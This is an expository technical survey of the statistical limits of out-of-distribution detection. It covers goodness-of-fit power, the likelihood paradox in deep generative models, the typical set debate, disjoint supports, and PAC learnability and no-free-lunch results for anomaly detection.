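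Janssen concludes that every test is most sensitive to a finite-dimensional set of departures and that its power is almost flat elsewhere. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, is most sensitive to shifts of the median. He advises statisticians to find out which departures the tests in their software detect best, and to choose one using knowledge of the experiment. In a follow-up, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, he found that even the best achievable average power becomes flat when the alternatives span many dimensions.

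### What a batch of inputs adds

Janssen's result applies to samples of any size, but it concerns departures that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. If the departure stays fixed, the power of many goodness-of-fit tests approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

Sometimes a second input is enough to detect an anomaly. Larsson and colleagues consider how to distinguish a source that always repeats one unknown number between 0 and 1 from a source that draws numbers evenly from that range. No test can guarantee to do better than chance with one number, but with two we only have to check whether they are equal. Two identical frames would likewise reveal the frozen camera, and a few points would reveal the diagonal ray. But a batch test that keeps only the log-densities could not detect the ray even with a million points, because those log-densities are distributed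 exactly as they are for normal data.

No batch size is large enough to detect every alternative. *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) notes that, without further restrictions, no test becomes reliable against all alternatives at once as the sample grows, even if they all differ from P by at least a fixed total variation distance. One reason is that a distribution can differ from P in ever finer detail. Let P again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let an out-distribution have density 1 + sin(2πkx), which forms k waves. Its total variation distance from P is about 0.32 for every k. But for any given test and batch size, the power falls towards the false positive rate as k increases and the waves become finer. A larger batch can reveal finer waves, but some will always be too fine for it to detect.

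Statisticians therefore restrict the alternatives a test must detect, for example to smooth densities. *Integral-Operator-Based Spectral Algorithms for Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2025) studies power over such a restricted class and notes that the smallest detectable difference depends heavily on how one measures difference. Guarantees for practical detectors often cover only false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests batches of tabular data for harmful shifts and proves a limit on the test's false positive rate. The test's power depends on how far the shift separates the data's features, and the paper leaves a detailed analysis of power to future work.

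### Drift and contamination in an unlabelled stream

A detector in use often receives an unlabelled mix of normal inputs and anomalies. Even if we know P and the distribution of the whole stream, we may not be able to tell what share of the stream is anomalous. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) explains why. A stream that is 90% P and 10% Q is also 80% P and 20% of another distribution that is half P and half Q. To choose between these descriptions, researchers usually assume that the anomaly distribution contains no share of P.

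P can also change over time. Suppose a factory's sensors start to give more high readings. The machines may be running hotter, in which case the readings are normal, or a few sensors may have failed. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that a detector without labels cannot always tell these cases apart, and calculates the resulting loss in performance.

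His theorem compares two worlds. Suppose, for example, that a higher score means more anomalous and the tolerated false positive rate is 10%. In the contaminated world, normal scores still follow P, but 5% of the stream consists of anomalies whose scores are distributed like the top 10% of P. In the drifted world there are no anomalies, and the distribution of normal scores has changed to match the contaminated world's mixture. The two streams have identical distributions, and the detector has the same earlier sample from P in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only these data must behave the same way in both.

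In the contaminated world, the part of the stream above P's old 10% threshold consists of 9.5% normal inputs and 5% anomalies, or 14.5% in total. Flagging all of it would catch every anomaly, and would wrongly flag only 10% of the normal inputs. In the drifted world, however, all of that 14.5% is normal, and the detector may flag only 10% of the stream. It can therefore flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the inputs above the old threshold. Since anomalies and normal inputs have the same distribution there, it catches at most 69% of the anomalies. For a false positive rate α and a share π of anomalies, the ceiling is:

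maximum power = α ÷ (π + α(1 − π))

With α at 10%, the ceiling is 91.7% when anomalies make up 1% of the stream and 52.6% when they make up 10%. It applies to any label-free method that keeps its false positive rate within the limit under drift. Balachandran's method for resetting the threshold retained a median of about 67% of the power of a threshold set with labels. He cautions that this doesn't mean the method is nearly optimal on his benchmarks, because their anomalies were easier to distinguish than the theorem's and part of the loss came from limited data.

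He also tested a second detector against anomalies that imitate normal data, by moving each anomaly part of the way towards its nearest normal example. The detector caught 61.5% of the anomalies before the move, 21.6% after they had moved a quarter of the way, 4.1% at halfway and 0.4% at three-quarters. It flagged about 4.5% of normal inputs throughout, so by the end, flagging inputs at random at the same rate would have caught more anomalies.

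### What the proposition leaves open

Proposition 1 shows that every score satisfying its condition has an out-distribution it cannot detect. A different test can still detect that out-distribution. If we know Q and it differs from P, Neyman and Pearson's method always gives a test with more power than its false positive rate. The test on direction detected every point on the diagonal ray, and Bishop's rule detected every point on the distant ring.

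The proposition also doesn't establish how often the undetectable distributions occur. A natural process is unlikely to reproduce the distances of a normal distribution exactly while putting every point on one ray. But frozen cameras are common, and an attacker might imitate normal data on purpose. How much a blind spot matters therefore depends on the application.

The results show that researchers can't rank tests without specifying the anomalies. Suppose two tests have the same false positive rate but flag different inputs. Each then flags some normal inputs that the other passes. If an out-distribution is confined to the normal inputs that only one test flags, that test has a power of 100% and the other has a power of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that comparing scores is useful only once researchers have agreed on a family of out-distributions.

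They favour the restriction that anomalies do not come from P's support, the region where P places probability. Their proof builds Q by reweighting inputs that P can produce, and the diagonal ray also lies inside P's support. If anomalies never fall there, neither example counts against using low density as a score.

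## Whether anomalies can lie where normal data also fall

Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher density to house numbers than to photographs. Researchers disagree about whether the exact density of the distribution that the photographs came from would also be high for house numbers. Some expect that it would, which would make low density the wrong criterion for an anomaly. Others expect it to be zero, because the source of the photographs would never produce a house number. In that case, Bishop's rule of treating low-density inputs as anomalies is sound, and the models' density estimates are wrong.

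### High density with almost no probability

Anyone who expects the density to stay high for house numbers must explain why they never appear among the photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, observe the same pattern in the models. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, despite assigning them high density. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned an entirely black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

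The standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density peaks at the origin, but nearly all draws land at a distance of about 28. The probability of a small region is roughly its density times its volume, and in many dimensions volume grows extremely fast with distance. The density is about 10¹²⁸ times higher at a distance of 14 than at 28, but a thin shell of radius 14 has about 10²³⁶ times less volume than an equally thin shell of radius 28, so it holds about 10¹⁰⁸ times less probability.

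Zhang and colleagues call the corresponding claim about images the typical set hypothesis. It holds that house numbers are like the inputs at distance 14, and that a detector should test for typicality instead of low density. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test for batches of inputs. The test flags a batch when:

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H| > ε

Here p is the model's density and H is its entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's own distribution. They estimated H from the training images. To set ε, they drew many batches from held-out normal images and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the share of anomalous batches that the test flagged with Glow. The test flagged at most 2% of normal batches in these cases. ImageNet is a larger and more varied collection of photographs.

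| Training data | Anomalies | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test failed completely in other cases. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces. The average for CIFAR-10 was even closer to the training average than the average for unseen faces was, so no ε would let the test flag CIFAR-10 and pass the unseen faces.

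Typicality gives mixed results with single images. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) trained a model on CIFAR-10 and compared two anomaly scores, low likelihood and distance from the typical likelihood. Switching to typicality raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69, but lowered it for celebrity faces from 0.88 to 0.77.

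They also found that a multivariate normal distribution fitted to CIFAR-10 fails in the same way as the deep models, with an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting house numbers by the low-likelihood rule. They take this as a reason to doubt that the failures come from a defect of deep networks. But a single normal distribution is a poor model of photographs, so misestimation could explain its failure equally well.

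In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a generative model as the source of normal data so that they could approximate the true density. They made anomalies by setting half of the model's internal code to zero, which moves an image towards the centre of the distribution. These anomalies had higher density than the normal images under the true model. Such anomalies can therefore exist, but Wang and colleagues built these to have higher density. They conclude that there is no clear-cut answer to whether real anomalies should receive higher likelihoods.

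### The case against the typical set

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical set hypothesis because it implies that house numbers lie in the support of P, since they could not otherwise have high density under P. According to their Proposition 2, if Q places any probability on the support of P, every test makes some errors. For example, if the sensor's readings follow a standard normal distribution until a fault adds 3 to each, a threshold at 1.5 minimises the sum of the two error rates but still misses 6.7% of the faulty readings and flags 6.7% of the normal ones.

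The proposition requires both distributions to have densities with respect to the same measure of volume. The diagonal ray, for example, lies in the support of the two-dimensional bell curve but has no area, so a test that flags only points exactly on the ray catches every anomaly there with a false positive rate of zero.

The proposition also allows the unavoidable error to be tiny. People easily tell house numbers from animals and vehicles, which rules out a large overlap, but the typical set hypothesis doesn't require a large overlap. In the 784-dimensional example, a test that flags every input within 20 of the origin would catch the inputs at distance 14 and almost never flag a normal one.

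Another consequence of overlap is that a wrong model can detect anomalies better than a perfect one. If we know both densities, the best score is the ratio p(x)/q(x), by Neyman and Pearson's result. A model whose density is proportional to this ratio misdescribes P, but it makes Bishop's rule as powerful as possible against Q. (Such a model exists only if the ratio has a finite integral.)

Li and colleagues give an example in which normal data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and anomalies follow one centred at 2. Scoring by the true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also marks very low numbers as anomalous. A model wrongly centred at −1 gives 0.919. Moving the centre further down brings the AUROC closer to its maximum of 0.921, while the model's fit to the normal data gets worse without limit.

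Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with images. They treated one Glow model as the true source of normal data and trained a second on 40,000 images drawn from it. The second model fitted the data worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension versus 3.45) but was better at detecting celebrity faces as anomalies (AUROC of 0.98 versus 0.96).

They consider this consequence implausible, but it is strange only if we expect the density of normal data to be the best score for every Q. Among imperfect models, a better fit doesn't guarantee better detection either. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partially trained models mostly outperform fully trained ones. Such comparisons can't settle the dispute, because disjoint supports guarantee good detection only if the model is perfect.

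Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice among small sets that hold nearly all of the probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The typical sequences have about 75 heads, so all heads is not one of them. Yet all heads is the most probable sequence, about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads. If we replace one of those 75-head sequences in the typical set with all heads, the set stays the same size and gains probability. Excluding the replaced sequence is arbitrary, and Zhang and colleagues argue that excluding all heads is no less arbitrary.

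If the order of the tosses is irrelevant, a rule should treat all sequences with 75 heads alike. Ignoring order is reasonable for coins, but that assumption comes from knowledge of the problem, and it still doesn't determine whether to flag a sequence of all heads.

### How a good model can be wrong about anomalies

If the supports are disjoint, the models must be wrong about house numbers. Zhang and colleagues show that a very small error is enough to make anomalies more probable than normal images. Suppose P is spread evenly over a million possible images, and 100 anomalous images lie outside its support. If a model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability evenly from the normal images to the anomalous ones, each anomaly has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any normal image. The model's average negative log-likelihood on normal data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156,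 and it generates an anomaly about once in 10,000 draws.

This is another reason typicality tests can work. If a model wrongly assigns some anomalies a very high density, their log-density will be far from the average, and a two-sided test will flag them. The test's success with house numbers is therefore not evidence that house numbers have high density under P.

A model's typical set can also differ from that of P. In experiments on synthetic data, *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found that the two sets often had little overlap, even when the family of models included the true distribution.

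### The support and the noise

The support has an advantage over density and typicality because a change of representation cannot move a point from outside the support to inside it. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to answer the argument from changes of representation. In two or more dimensions, the edge of the support is also the only boundary that a rule based on P alone can set while satisfying the invariance principle.

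Le Lan and Dinh reply that this edge is fragile. They accept that CIFAR-10 and the house numbers can be assumed disjoint, but adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either distribution gives it positive density at every point in pixel space, so the supports overlap. They recommend some scepticism about complete disjointness because intuitions about density can mislead, as they do for the normal distribution in many dimensions.

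Noise of this kind barely affects how well a detector can do. Suppose we measure a dart's distance with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.01. A dart on the rim, at a distance of 1, then has a chance below 10⁻⁸⁸ of giving a reading of 1.2 or more. But every reading now has a density above zero, so the detector can no longer use zero density as its test for anomalies. Someone must decide how low a density counts as practically zero, and a density threshold depends on the coordinates, so the argument from representation applies again.

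The reply also depends on the noise being unbounded. If measurement errors never exceed 0.05, no dart on the board can give a reading above 1.05, so 1.2 stays outside the support. A finite set of measurements cannot show whether larger errors are impossible or just too rare to have occurred.

### Other explanations of the failures

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) find that the way a flow processes images makes its density high on some collections of images and not others. Each layer adjusts some of the pixels using the others, and the likelihood is high when the layer can accurately predict the pixels it adjusts. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture, so a flow trained on clothing also predicts the pixels of handwritten digits well. The researchers could explicitly train flows to separate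 two collections, but ordinary training did not produce this separation.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020), Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues found that Glow models ranked images by likelihood almost identically whether they were trained on CIFAR-10 or on house numbers. They also replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which favour local patterns, with fully connected ones. The new model fitted Fashion-MNIST worse (4.8 bits per dimension, compared with 2.9), but its AUROC against MNIST digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81. These results favour misestimation as the explanation, because they link the high likelihoods to the model's design.

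Entropy offers an explanation that could apply even to a perfect model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity, which gives:

(average log p under P) − (average log p under Q) = D(Q‖p) − D(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model p describes a distribution, and H is entropy, which is lower for simpler data. For a perfect model, D(P‖p) is zero. If Q is much simpler than P, the difference in entropy can outweigh D(Q‖p) and give anomalies a higher average log-likelihood than normal data.

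In the 784-dimensional example, let Q be a normal distribution with half P's standard deviation, so its draws land about 14 from the origin. In natural-log units, D(Q‖p) is 249 and Q's entropy is 543 lower than P's. The average log-density is therefore 294 higher for anomalies than for draws from P, which corresponds to the same density ratio of about 10¹²⁸ as before. But if Q lies outside the support of P, D(Q‖p) is infinite for a perfect model and the anomalies' average log-density is minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that poor fit may then be part of the problem, since no one observes infinite values.

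In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the role of entropy by adding slight Gaussian noise to images of house numbers. As the noise increased, the AUROC of Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose from very low to nearly 1, although the images still showed house numbers. The experiment shows that the model's likelihood responds strongly to entropy, but it does not show whether the true density would too.

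Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, assume that normal data and anomalies have disjoint supports and that simple images vary in fewer directions than complex ones. A model can then put a thin, tall spike of density around the simple images. In their three-dimensional illustration, normal data spread out in two directions and anomalies in only one. If the spread is 1 in those directions and one ten-millionth in the others, a model that gives the anomalies one millionth of the probability still has ten times as much density at their centre as at the centre of the normal data. Typicality also relies on high density in a negligible volume, but Kamkari and colleagues attribute this to the model's error, not to P.

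Researchers have not settled on one explanation for the paradox. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) still cites typicality, while *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) cites the models' focus on low-level pixel statistics. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still lists the paradox as a limit on how reliable likelihood scores are.

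The failure is much less common outside raw images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets. Its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of the 14 methods. They counted a failure only when enough rival detectors beat the flow by a clear margin, and such failures were rare. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. The typicality explanation implies that the number of dimensions matters, and the pixel-correlation explanation implies that the correlations matter, so the result doesn't decide between them.

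### Disjoint support as an assumption

Whether the supports are disjoint depends on Q as well as P, and the designer of a detector usually doesn't know Q. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of disjoint supports is untestable even for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. If the source of a photograph collection produced a house number once in a billion images, a sample of 50,000 images would have only a 0.005% chance of containing one, so it would almost certainly look like a sample from a source that never produces them.

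The assumption that anomalies lie where normal data do not is false for some anomalies. A frozen camera repeats a frame it took while working, and a sensor stuck near zero gives readings that a working sensor also gives. The assumption is reasonable for pictures of house numbers among pictures of animals and vehicles, but we accept it because we know what the pictures show and how people collected them.

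Disjoint support is therefore a prior assumption about anomalies, though less specific than naming Q. Kamkari and colleagues adopt it explicitly because they consider OOD detection ill-posed without it. If it holds and we know P exactly, the task has a definite answer, which is to flag everything outside P's support. A learner with only a sample must also work out where the support ends, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that disjoint supports alone do not always make this possible.

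## What can be learned from normal data alone

Most designers have only a finite sample from P, the distribution of normal data, and no anomalies. In ordinary classification, they would have labelled examples of every class and could estimate how often a rule goes wrong on each. With only normal examples, they can estimate how often a rule wrongly flags normal data, but not how often it misses anomalies. Any information about the out-distribution Q must come from a prior assumption.

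### What counts as learning

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which asks how many examples a learner needs to find a nearly optimal rule with high probability. The paper represents the prior assumption as a domain space, a set of pairs (P, Q) in which P is the distribution of normal data and Q is the distribution of anomalies. The learner is given the domain space and a sample from P, but is not told which pair is the true one. The broadest domain space contains every pair, while a narrower one might contain only pairs with disjoint supports.

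The risk of a rule is its overall error rate when a share α of the inputs are anomalies:

risk = (1 − α) × (false positive rate) + α × (share of anomalies missed)

A rule that passes everything has a risk of α, and one that flags everything has a risk of 1 − α. Fang and colleagues also count normal inputs that the rule puts in the wrong class, but the difficulties arise even with a single normal class.

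In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learning:

- OOD detection is uniformly learnable if a sample size chosen in advance is enough for every pair in the domain space. Formally, there is a function N(ε, δ) such that, for every pair, a learner with at most N(ε, δ) normal examples finds a rule whose risk is within ε of the lowest possible, with probability at least 1 − δ.
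- It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner can reach the same guarantee by drawing examples until it decides to stop. It must stop eventually, but the number of examples may depend on P and need not have a common limit.

Normal data spread over ten thousand clusters take more examples to learn than data spread over ten. A non-uniform learner can keep drawing examples until new ones rarely land in unseen clusters.

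### Why no guarantee covers every distribution

The central guarantee of classification is distribution-free, meaning that the required sample size does not depend on how the data are distributed. It depends on the variety of the candidate rules, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection has no such guarantee. Detection is not learnable if the domain space contains every pair of normal and anomalous distributions and the candidate rules include at least two different ways of dividing inputs into normal and anomalous.

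Their proof starts from a necessary condition. The learner does not know α, so the rule it returns has to be nearly optimal for every α. If we plot the risk of a single rule against α, we get a straight line from its false positive rate at α = 0 to its miss rate at α = 1. A single rule can stay close to the lowest possible risk everywhere only if the lowest risk is also a straight line. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition:

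lowest risk at α = (1 − α) × (lowest false positive rate) + α × (lowest miss rate)

The equation can fail when the supports overlap. For the sensor whose fault adds 3 to every reading, passing everything brings the false positive rate to zero, and flagging everything brings the miss rate to zero, so the right-hand side is zero for every α. But when α is 1/2, no rule has a risk below 6.7%. In simulations with overlapping supports, Fang and colleagues found that the average risk of an established detector followed a straight line as α changed, whether it had 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 training examples. The lowest possible risk followed a bent line, so the detector could not match it.

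This result is narrower than the word "unlearnable" suggests. It would hold even if the learner knew P and Q exactly, because α is the only missing information. We can still flag the upper tail of the sensor's readings at a 5% false positive rate without knowing α. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detection can be learnable despite overlap when α is known.

The AUROC does not depend on α, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility result for it. The uniform P again provides an example, this time with one possible out-distribution Q on each half of its range. The best score against either half alone has an AUROC of 0.75. But an even mixture of the two halves is P itself, so any score's average AUROC over them is 0.5, and no single score reaches 0.75 against both. A learner that receives only normal examples does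 not know Q, so it cannot tell which half to guard against.

Disjoint supports remove the overlap between normal and anomalous inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable from the risk if the candidate rules have a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. Rules that accept a single interval of numbers meet all three conditions. Suppose the normal readings are 1, 3 and 5, equally often, and every anomaly is a 2. An interval can accept all the normal readings or exclude 2, but not both. When α is 1/2, the lowest risk is 1/6, achieved by accepting only the numbers from 3 to 5, so the linear condition fails again.

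### Where learning is possible

The same work identifies cases in which a learner can succeed. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the supports are disjoint, a learner can accept exactly the inputs in its training sample. It never accepts an anomaly, and it flags fewer and fewer normal inputs as the sample grows. For this to work with a single normal class, Fang and colleagues prove that the set of rules available to the learner must contain every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. They also prove that some fully connected neural network can learn detection for all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

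Another case restricts P to a finite list of distributions. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds: for each P on the list, one rule must come close to both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest miss rate for every Q that can occur with P. The excess risk can then shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. Fang and colleagues consider this case practical because researchers only have finitely many datasets. But a finite list only makes P easier to identify. Compatibility is also an assumption about the anomalies, and without it detection is not learnable even when P is known.

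Learning is also possible if P and Q together fill the space fairly evenly, some candidate rule makes no errors, and the class of rules is not too rich. The first condition means that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b relative to some measure of volume μ, and that the total volume is finite.

A simple learner shows why this helps when there is one normal class. It chooses the rule with the smallest volume among those that accept every example. With enough examples, this rule accepts nearly all of P. Since the density of P is at least 2/b throughout its support, the rule leaves out only a small volume of the support. The rule's total volume is no larger than the support's, so the part outside the support is no larger than the part left out. Few anomalies fall there because the density of Q is at most 2b. The argument would fail if the anomalies could all be concentrated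 at one point.

### Every sample fits infinitely many pairs

The interval example fails because the learner has too few rules to choose from. Garov and Chaudhuri let the learner return any set of inputs and set no limit on how long it waits before stopping. They prove that disjoint supports are still not enough.

Suppose the normal distribution P is uniform between 0 and 1, and a learner sees 1,000 examples before choosing a set of numbers to accept as normal. In a second case, the normal data are uniform over the same interval except for a gap one millionth wide, and every anomaly lies at the centre of that gap. The supports of the normal data and the anomalies are disjoint, but 1,000 examples from the full interval all miss the gap 99.9% of the time. The learner can therefore hardly distinguish the two cases and will usually accept the same set in both. If that set contains the centre of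 the gap, the learner misses every anomaly in the second case.

Suppose normal data are numbers between 0 and 1, possibly with a gap where none occur. The gap could be anywhere, so a cautious learner has to flag almost every number in the interval, including almost all future normal data. More examples don't solve the problem. Even when there is no gap, the learner has to stop collecting examples at some point, and a narrow enough gap could contain none of the examples collected by then.

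Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for every learner, some pair of normal and anomaly distributions with disjoint supports gives an expected risk of at least α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are anomalies, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of labeling every input normal.

The construction also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had proposed that compatibility is enough whenever the class of rules is learnable from labelled examples of both kinds. Consider the rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Their VC dimension is 1, so they are easy to learn from labelled examples. For each gap, the rule that excludes its centre makes no errors. If the anomalies for the uncut interval all lie at 2, any of the rules works there. Compatibility therefore holds, but the learner still has to guess which number to exclude. (The paper's printed counterexample needs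 small repairs, such as allowing only one anomalous point for each normal distribution, but the refutation then holds.)

### A no-free-lunch theorem on six points

Garov and Chaudhuri prove a no-free-lunch theorem for OOD detection, which states that no learner succeeds on every problem in a sufficiently rich collection. A domain space shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, it contains a pair (P, Q) in which P covers one group and Q covers the other. Uniform learning is impossible if the domain space shatters arbitrarily large sets and doesn't restrict how P and Q spread their probability within their supports.

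Six points are enough to show the argument for a learner that gets two examples. Someone secretly chooses four of the points as normal and two as anomalous, and makes the points within each group equally likely. Suppose the learner draws points 1 and 4. Two of the remaining points are normal and two are anomalous, and all six ways of assigning them fit the sample equally well:

| Possibility | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
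|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | anomaly | anomaly |
| 2 | normal | anomaly | normal | anomaly |
| 3 | normal | anomaly | anomaly | normal |
| 4 | anomaly | normal | normal | anomaly |
| 5 | anomaly | normal | anomaly | normal |
| 6 | anomaly | anomaly | normal | normal |

If the learner passes all four points, it misses every anomaly, so its risk is α. If it flags all four, it flags half of the normal data, so its risk is (1 − α)/2. Passing some and flagging others gives an average risk between these values. If the learner draws the same point twice, it has even less information.

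For a learner with N examples, the proof uses 3N points, of which 2N are normal. For any such learner, some choice of the normal points makes the expected risk at least α or (1 − α)/2, whichever is smaller, where α is the fraction of inputs that are anomalies. If α is at most 1/3, the smaller value is α, so no learner can guarantee a lower risk than it would get by labelling every input normal.

This limits how useful the positive result for finitely many inputs is. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 shades of grey. Because that number is finite, detection is learnable for disjoint supports, but the six-point argument applies to any sample smaller than a third of that number.

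A finite limit on shattering also does not guarantee that detection is learnable. Each out-distribution in the domain space built from gaps consists of a single point, so the space can shatter only one point at a time, yet no learner succeeds on it.

### What each further assumption buys

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious procedure that makes use of stronger assumptions. Given a sample, the learner considers every pair (P, Q) in the domain space whose P could have produced it. It flags any input in the support of Q for at least one of those pairs and accepts the rest. If the assumptions are true, the real pair is among those considered, so the learner never accepts an anomaly.

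If the learner assumes only that normal and anomalous data have disjoint supports, any input outside the sample could be an anomaly, so it accepts only the examples in the sample. With continuous data, this produces false positives on practically all future normal inputs. Further assumptions rule out some pairs of normal and anomalous distributions, which lets the learner accept more inputs.

| Assumption added to disjoint supports | What the learner accepts | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
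|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the examples | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Everything within τ of an example | Yes | If the support of P has a known maximum diameter |
| Hölder-continuous density for P or Q | Small cells with enough examples in them | Yes | If the support of P has a known maximum diameter |
| Convex support for P | The convex hull of the examples | Only on a line | Only on a line |
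| Convex support for P, and P has a density | The convex hull of the examples | Yes | Only on a line |

If anomalies are known to lie at least a distance τ from the support of P, no anomaly can be closer than τ to a normal example. If the support also has a diameter of at most R, the learner can cover it with cubes small enough that one normal example rules out anomalies throughout its cube. The proof allows for up to (2√n × R/τ)ⁿ cubes in n dimensions. With R at 1 and τ at 0.1, that is 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in ten, and the sample size in the proof is larger still. Without a maximum diameter, P may be spread over any number of far-apart clusters, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

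Hölder continuity limits how quickly a density q can change. For fixed constants C and γ, it requires:

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^γ

The density of anomalies is smooth and is zero on the support of P, so it stays low nearby. Suppose normal data lie between 0 and 1, C is 2 and γ is 1. The learner divides the interval into 100 cells of width 0.01 and accepts every cell that contains an example. The density of anomalies in such a cell is at most 0.02, so the accepted cells contain at most 2% of the anomalies in total. If P has the smooth density instead, normal data are sparse near the anomalies. The learner can then accept only cells with enough examples and still reject few normal inputs.

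Fang and colleagues called the detection of anomalies close to the normal data an open question. An example is detecting photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, with a detector trained on CIFAR-10. Assuming smoothness gives a partial answer, because it allows the supports of the normal and anomalous distributions to touch. Garov and Chaudhuri note that many standard distributions, including the Gaussian, have Hölder-continuous densities. But a Gaussian's support is the whole space, so if P is Gaussian, no anomaly distribution can have a support disjoint from P's.

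The support of P is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex support contains the convex hull of the examples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. On a line, the hull is the interval from the lowest example to the highest. With 99 examples from a continuous distribution, an average of 2% of future normal data falls outside this interval.

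In two dimensions, the same method can reject almost all normal data. If P spreads 99% of its probability over the edge of a disc and 1% inside, the convex hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the examples, so it contains at most 1% of the normal data. The learner can't safely accept more, because anomalies might lie in a thin slice between the hull and the edge. Requiring P to have a density solves this problem, since the edge then has zero probability. But P can still put most of its probability in an arbitrarily thin ring near the edge, so no sample size is large enough for every such P.

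All these theorems concern the worst pair in the domain space. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that detectors do better in practice partly because no adversary chooses the data, and they suggest studying average risk instead. But computing an average requires deciding how likely each pair is, which is another assumption about the anomalies.

### What happens when the coordinates change

A continuous invertible change of coordinates keeps disjoint supports disjoint, and it doesn't change how many inputs there are or which sets a domain space shatters. The theorems do not address reparametrization, but these facts follow from the definitions. The impossibility result for disjoint supports therefore holds in any such coordinates.

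The domain space also remains learnable if we translate every pair in it into the new coordinates, because the learner can translate its examples back. But "supports more than τ apart" describes different pairs in each coordinate system. For example, jet masses of 10 and 11 GeV differ by about 0.095 in their natural logarithms, while masses of 500 and 501 GeV differ by only 0.002. Given an example at 500 GeV, a learner using masses and a distance of 1 GeV accepts everything from 499 to 501 GeV, while one using logarithms and a distance of 0.095 accepts everything from about 455 to 550 GeV.

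A change of coordinates can easily impose a maximum diameter. For example, tanh maps the whole number line into the interval from −1 to 1. But it also squeezes points far from zero together, so a minimum gap of τ between supports in the original coordinates no longer guarantees any fixed gap in the new ones.

Smoothness can disappear in the same way. Suppose the distance x of a dart from the centre of a board of radius 1 has density 6x(1 − x), which falls to zero at both the centre and the rim and never has a slope steeper than 6. If we record x⁴ instead, the density becomes 1.5(1 − x)/x². This grows without limit near the centre, so no choice of C and γ makes it Hölder continuous.

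On a line, a continuous invertible map turns intervals into intervals, so the result for convex supports still holds. In the plane, such a map can make a convex region non-convex. Suppose the normal data fill a thin rectangle, with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.1, and the second coordinate is changed from y to y + x². The two lower corners move to a height of 1, while at x = 0 the data stay between 0 and 0.1. The convex hull now contains the point halfway between those corners, (0, 1), which lies well outside the region of normal data. A learner that assumes convexity in the new coordinates can therefore accept anomalies.

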